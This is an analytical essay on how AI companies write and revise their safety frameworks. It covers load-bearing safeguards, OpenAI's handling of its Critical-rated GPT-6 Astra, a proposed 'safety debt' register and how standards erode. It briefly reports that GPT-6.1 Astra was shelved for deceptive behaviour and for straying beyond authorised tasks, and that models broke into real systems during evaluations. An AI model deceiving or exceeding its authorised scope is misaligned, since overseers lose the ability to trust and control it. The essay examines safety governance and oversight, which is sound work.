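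An earlier version called for a "strong affirmative case" that people would be accountable for, and said Anthropic would specify the requirements more precisely when models could do software tasks that take 2 to 8 hours. The later version describes the evidence in more detail but still doesn't define an acceptable risk.

Another amendment narrowed the security standard, which had required protection against groups such as organised cybercriminals. Shortly before the standard took effect in 2025, Anthropic removed the requirement to protect against insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* suggests that Anthropic probably couldn't meet the original standard. It also argues that the exception is wider than it looks, because an outsider can often hack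 an insider's account.

Anthropic might have had a good reason to change the standard, since protecting a company against its own staff is extremely hard. But a standard that changes just before a company has to meet it puts little pressure on the company to improve its tools.

### When a release depends on its safeguards

Until 2025, companies could usually justify a release by arguing that the model was too weak to do great harm. Within a few months that year, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their strongest models might give dangerous help with biological weapons. They then had to argue that their safeguards made the models safe anyway. The post on AI Lab Watch calls such safeguards load-bearing, meaning that the case for the model's safety depends on them.

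The four companies offered very different evidence for similar claims. Anthropic and OpenAI outlined how their classifiers worked and published reasonable evidence that they were robust. Google DeepMind revealed almost nothing about its safeguards against misuse. xAI said it had installed "filters" without explaining what they were. The value of a rule that requires a result depends on the evidence a company has to show.

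Safeguards that a system's safety depends on, such as Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5, are hard to replace because engineers have to prove that a new safeguard is at least as good before they remove the old one.

GPT-6 Astra was a harder test of OpenAI's framework. The 2025 text required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the text contained no such standard. OpenAI expected to update it before any model became that capable, but the evidence about Astra's hacking ability came before the update. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, two weeks before it confirmed that Astra was Critical.

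After its two-week training pause, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, after concluding that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. Whether the pause satisfied the halt clause depends on when OpenAI had specified good enough safeguards, and the framework leaves that judgement to OpenAI.

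OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitors provided further protection, and at first only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. But the framework sets no minimum refusal rate, so even someone who repeated the tests and got the same numbers couldn't tell whether Astra had passed.

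Companies with similar rules can also reach opposite decisions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were strong enough for it to carry on. By then, Anthropic had found that its models had also broken into real systems during evaluations. Its safeguards may have been better than OpenAI's, or it may have been less cautious, and an outsider cannot tell which from either company's rules.

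### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, to do more complex work without human help. The launch was due in October, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it had cancelled the release because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) attributes the decision to the model's tendency to deceive. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that the model had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

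A rule requiring particular safety tools would probably not have stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model could have had every classifier and monitor that protected its predecessor, and an inspector checking only for those tools would have approved it. The problem was how the model behaved, which only a standard for results would catch.

The decision is also fairly good evidence that such a standard can restrain a company. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, so cancelling a leading product was embarrassing as well as expensive. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the cancellation may have set OpenAI back by little more than a month. Unless OpenAI publishes its pass marks, outsiders can't tell whether it held GPT-6.1 to the same standard as GPT-6 or a higher one.

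OpenAI has begun to make its judgements easier to examine. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any major reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, which give a full argument, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls a full safety case an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

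In November, OpenAI invited four outside organisations to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors with this kind of access could judge whether a safeguard works, which is much more useful than confirming that it exists. They could also say when a better one is available, if OpenAI lets them look into that.

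### Keeping track of safety debt

A company can meet all these rules and still lose track of safeguards it meant to replace. Wallich and Douglas (2026) propose treating such shortcuts as "AI safety debt", with a principal, interest and exposure. The company would record each debt on a card with a review date. For an outdated filter, the principal could be the cost of replacing it properly, the interest the extra cost of running it until then, and the exposure the harm it might let through.

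In one example, a developer turns a chatbot into an agent and adds filters to deal with the new risks. The system comes to depend on the filters, and they become hard to replace.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A company gives its chatbot access to customers' email. Strict permissions limiting what the chatbot can do would cost $2 million and remove nearly all the risk. The launch is close, so engineers instead spend $300,000 on filters that look for dangerous commands. A year later, two other teams launch agents that rely on the same filters. Each product has the same running cost and risk as the first, and engineers would now have to test any replacement with all three.

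| Entry on the debt card | At launch | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Principal (cost of a proper replacement) | $2.0 million | $3.5 million |
| Interest (extra running cost per year) | $0.4 million | $1.2 million |
| Exposure (expected harm per year) | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |

Doing the job properly at the start would have cost the company $2 million. If it waits a year and then replaces the filters, the total is 0.3 + 0.4 + 1.0 + 3.5 = $5.2 million. Waiting longer is even worse, because the filters now cost $4.2 million a year in interest and exposure. But a manager who remembers that they cost only $300,000 to build may doubt that removing them is worth $3.5 million.

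The shortcut is sometimes the better choice. If the company had planned to withdraw the agent after six months, the filters would have cost a total of $1 million, half the price of the permissions. A debt card lets a company take the shortcut without forgetting that it has done so. The best review date would have been just before the second team started to rely on the filters, while replacing them still cost $2 million. Like the stopping rules that help people abandon failing projects, the date works best if the company sets it before anyone grows attached to the filters.

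The team that took the shortcut will often estimate the exposure on the card itself, and it has a strong incentive to underestimate it. The company would need someone else to check the estimates, and someone with a budget to fix the shortcuts.

No AI company is publicly known to keep such a register. The nearest equivalent in OpenAI's two frameworks is a requirement to document why a model's risks are acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This is close to the purpose of a debt card. OpenAI's Safeguards Reports must also mention notable limitations. But neither framework requires an estimate of the cost of replacing each safeguard or a deadline for reconsidering it. Adding both would take little work, since staff already have to write the reports.

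### Rules that are easy to change are easy to weaken

A company that can quickly update its rules when a better safeguard appears can also quickly relax them when they become inconvenient. Anthropic's exception for insiders may be an example. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that other policies covered it. Handling persuasion under other policies may be sensible, but it means that a model's power to persuade can't block a release under the framework.

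Some rules specify in advance when a company may lower its safeguards. OpenAI may reduce its own requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, discloses the change publicly, and remains more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause, and Google DeepMind's made its commitments partly dependent on what other companies do. These clauses have some logic, because one careful company can't prevent a harm that a careless one makes easy. But companies could each lower their standards in response to one another, and it's easy to be more protective than a competitor with almost no safeguards.

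A company can also weaken its rules by neglecting the people who apply them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

Standards may slip even when everyone follows the rules. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with the organisations behind three disasters. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had seen seal damage on earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was dangerous. Boeing gradually gave more power to the software that later crashed two of its 737 MAX aircraft, and staff judged each change acceptable. Boeing's own employees did much of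 the safety work that the US regulator was supposed to oversee.

AI companies likewise define, run and enforce most of their own safety tests. Barkett and colleagues recommend requiring separate evidence of safety for each new generation of models, whereas OpenAI reuses safeguards and the tests behind them.

The comparison shows how standards can slip, but not how often they do. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and didn't compare these with organisations that relied on past success and came to no harm. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample, since the burden of proof seems to have fallen on those who wanted to launch it.

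It would be better to make it easy to change a tool but hard to lower the required result, because making all the rules rigid would bring back the problem with password expiry. A safety team could freely replace a classifier whenever the new one misses no more attacks on a fresh test and wrongly blocks no more customers than the old one. Lowering the pass mark could require approval from the board and an outside assessor. OpenAI currently uses the same process for any change to its Preparedness Framework, whether the change strengthens or weakens protection.

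Publishing the reasons for a change helps less if it happens after the change takes effect. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI has up to 30 days after an update to publish it. It could relax a requirement, release a model under the new rule a week later, and publish its reasons two weeks after that. If OpenAI had to publish any weakening before it took effect, critics could object while there was still time to reverse it.

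Governments face the same choice when they write laws. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges them to establish "consensus safeguards today" and strengthen the rules as models improve. If those safeguards are particular tools, the law could keep them in use long after the consensus has changed, because a legislature usually takes longer than a company to amend its rules. If they are results, the law needs to state them precisely enough for someone outside the company to measure. A company that has promised to "sufficiently minimize" a risk can later accept a little more of it without amending its rules, so no change log will record the weaker standard.
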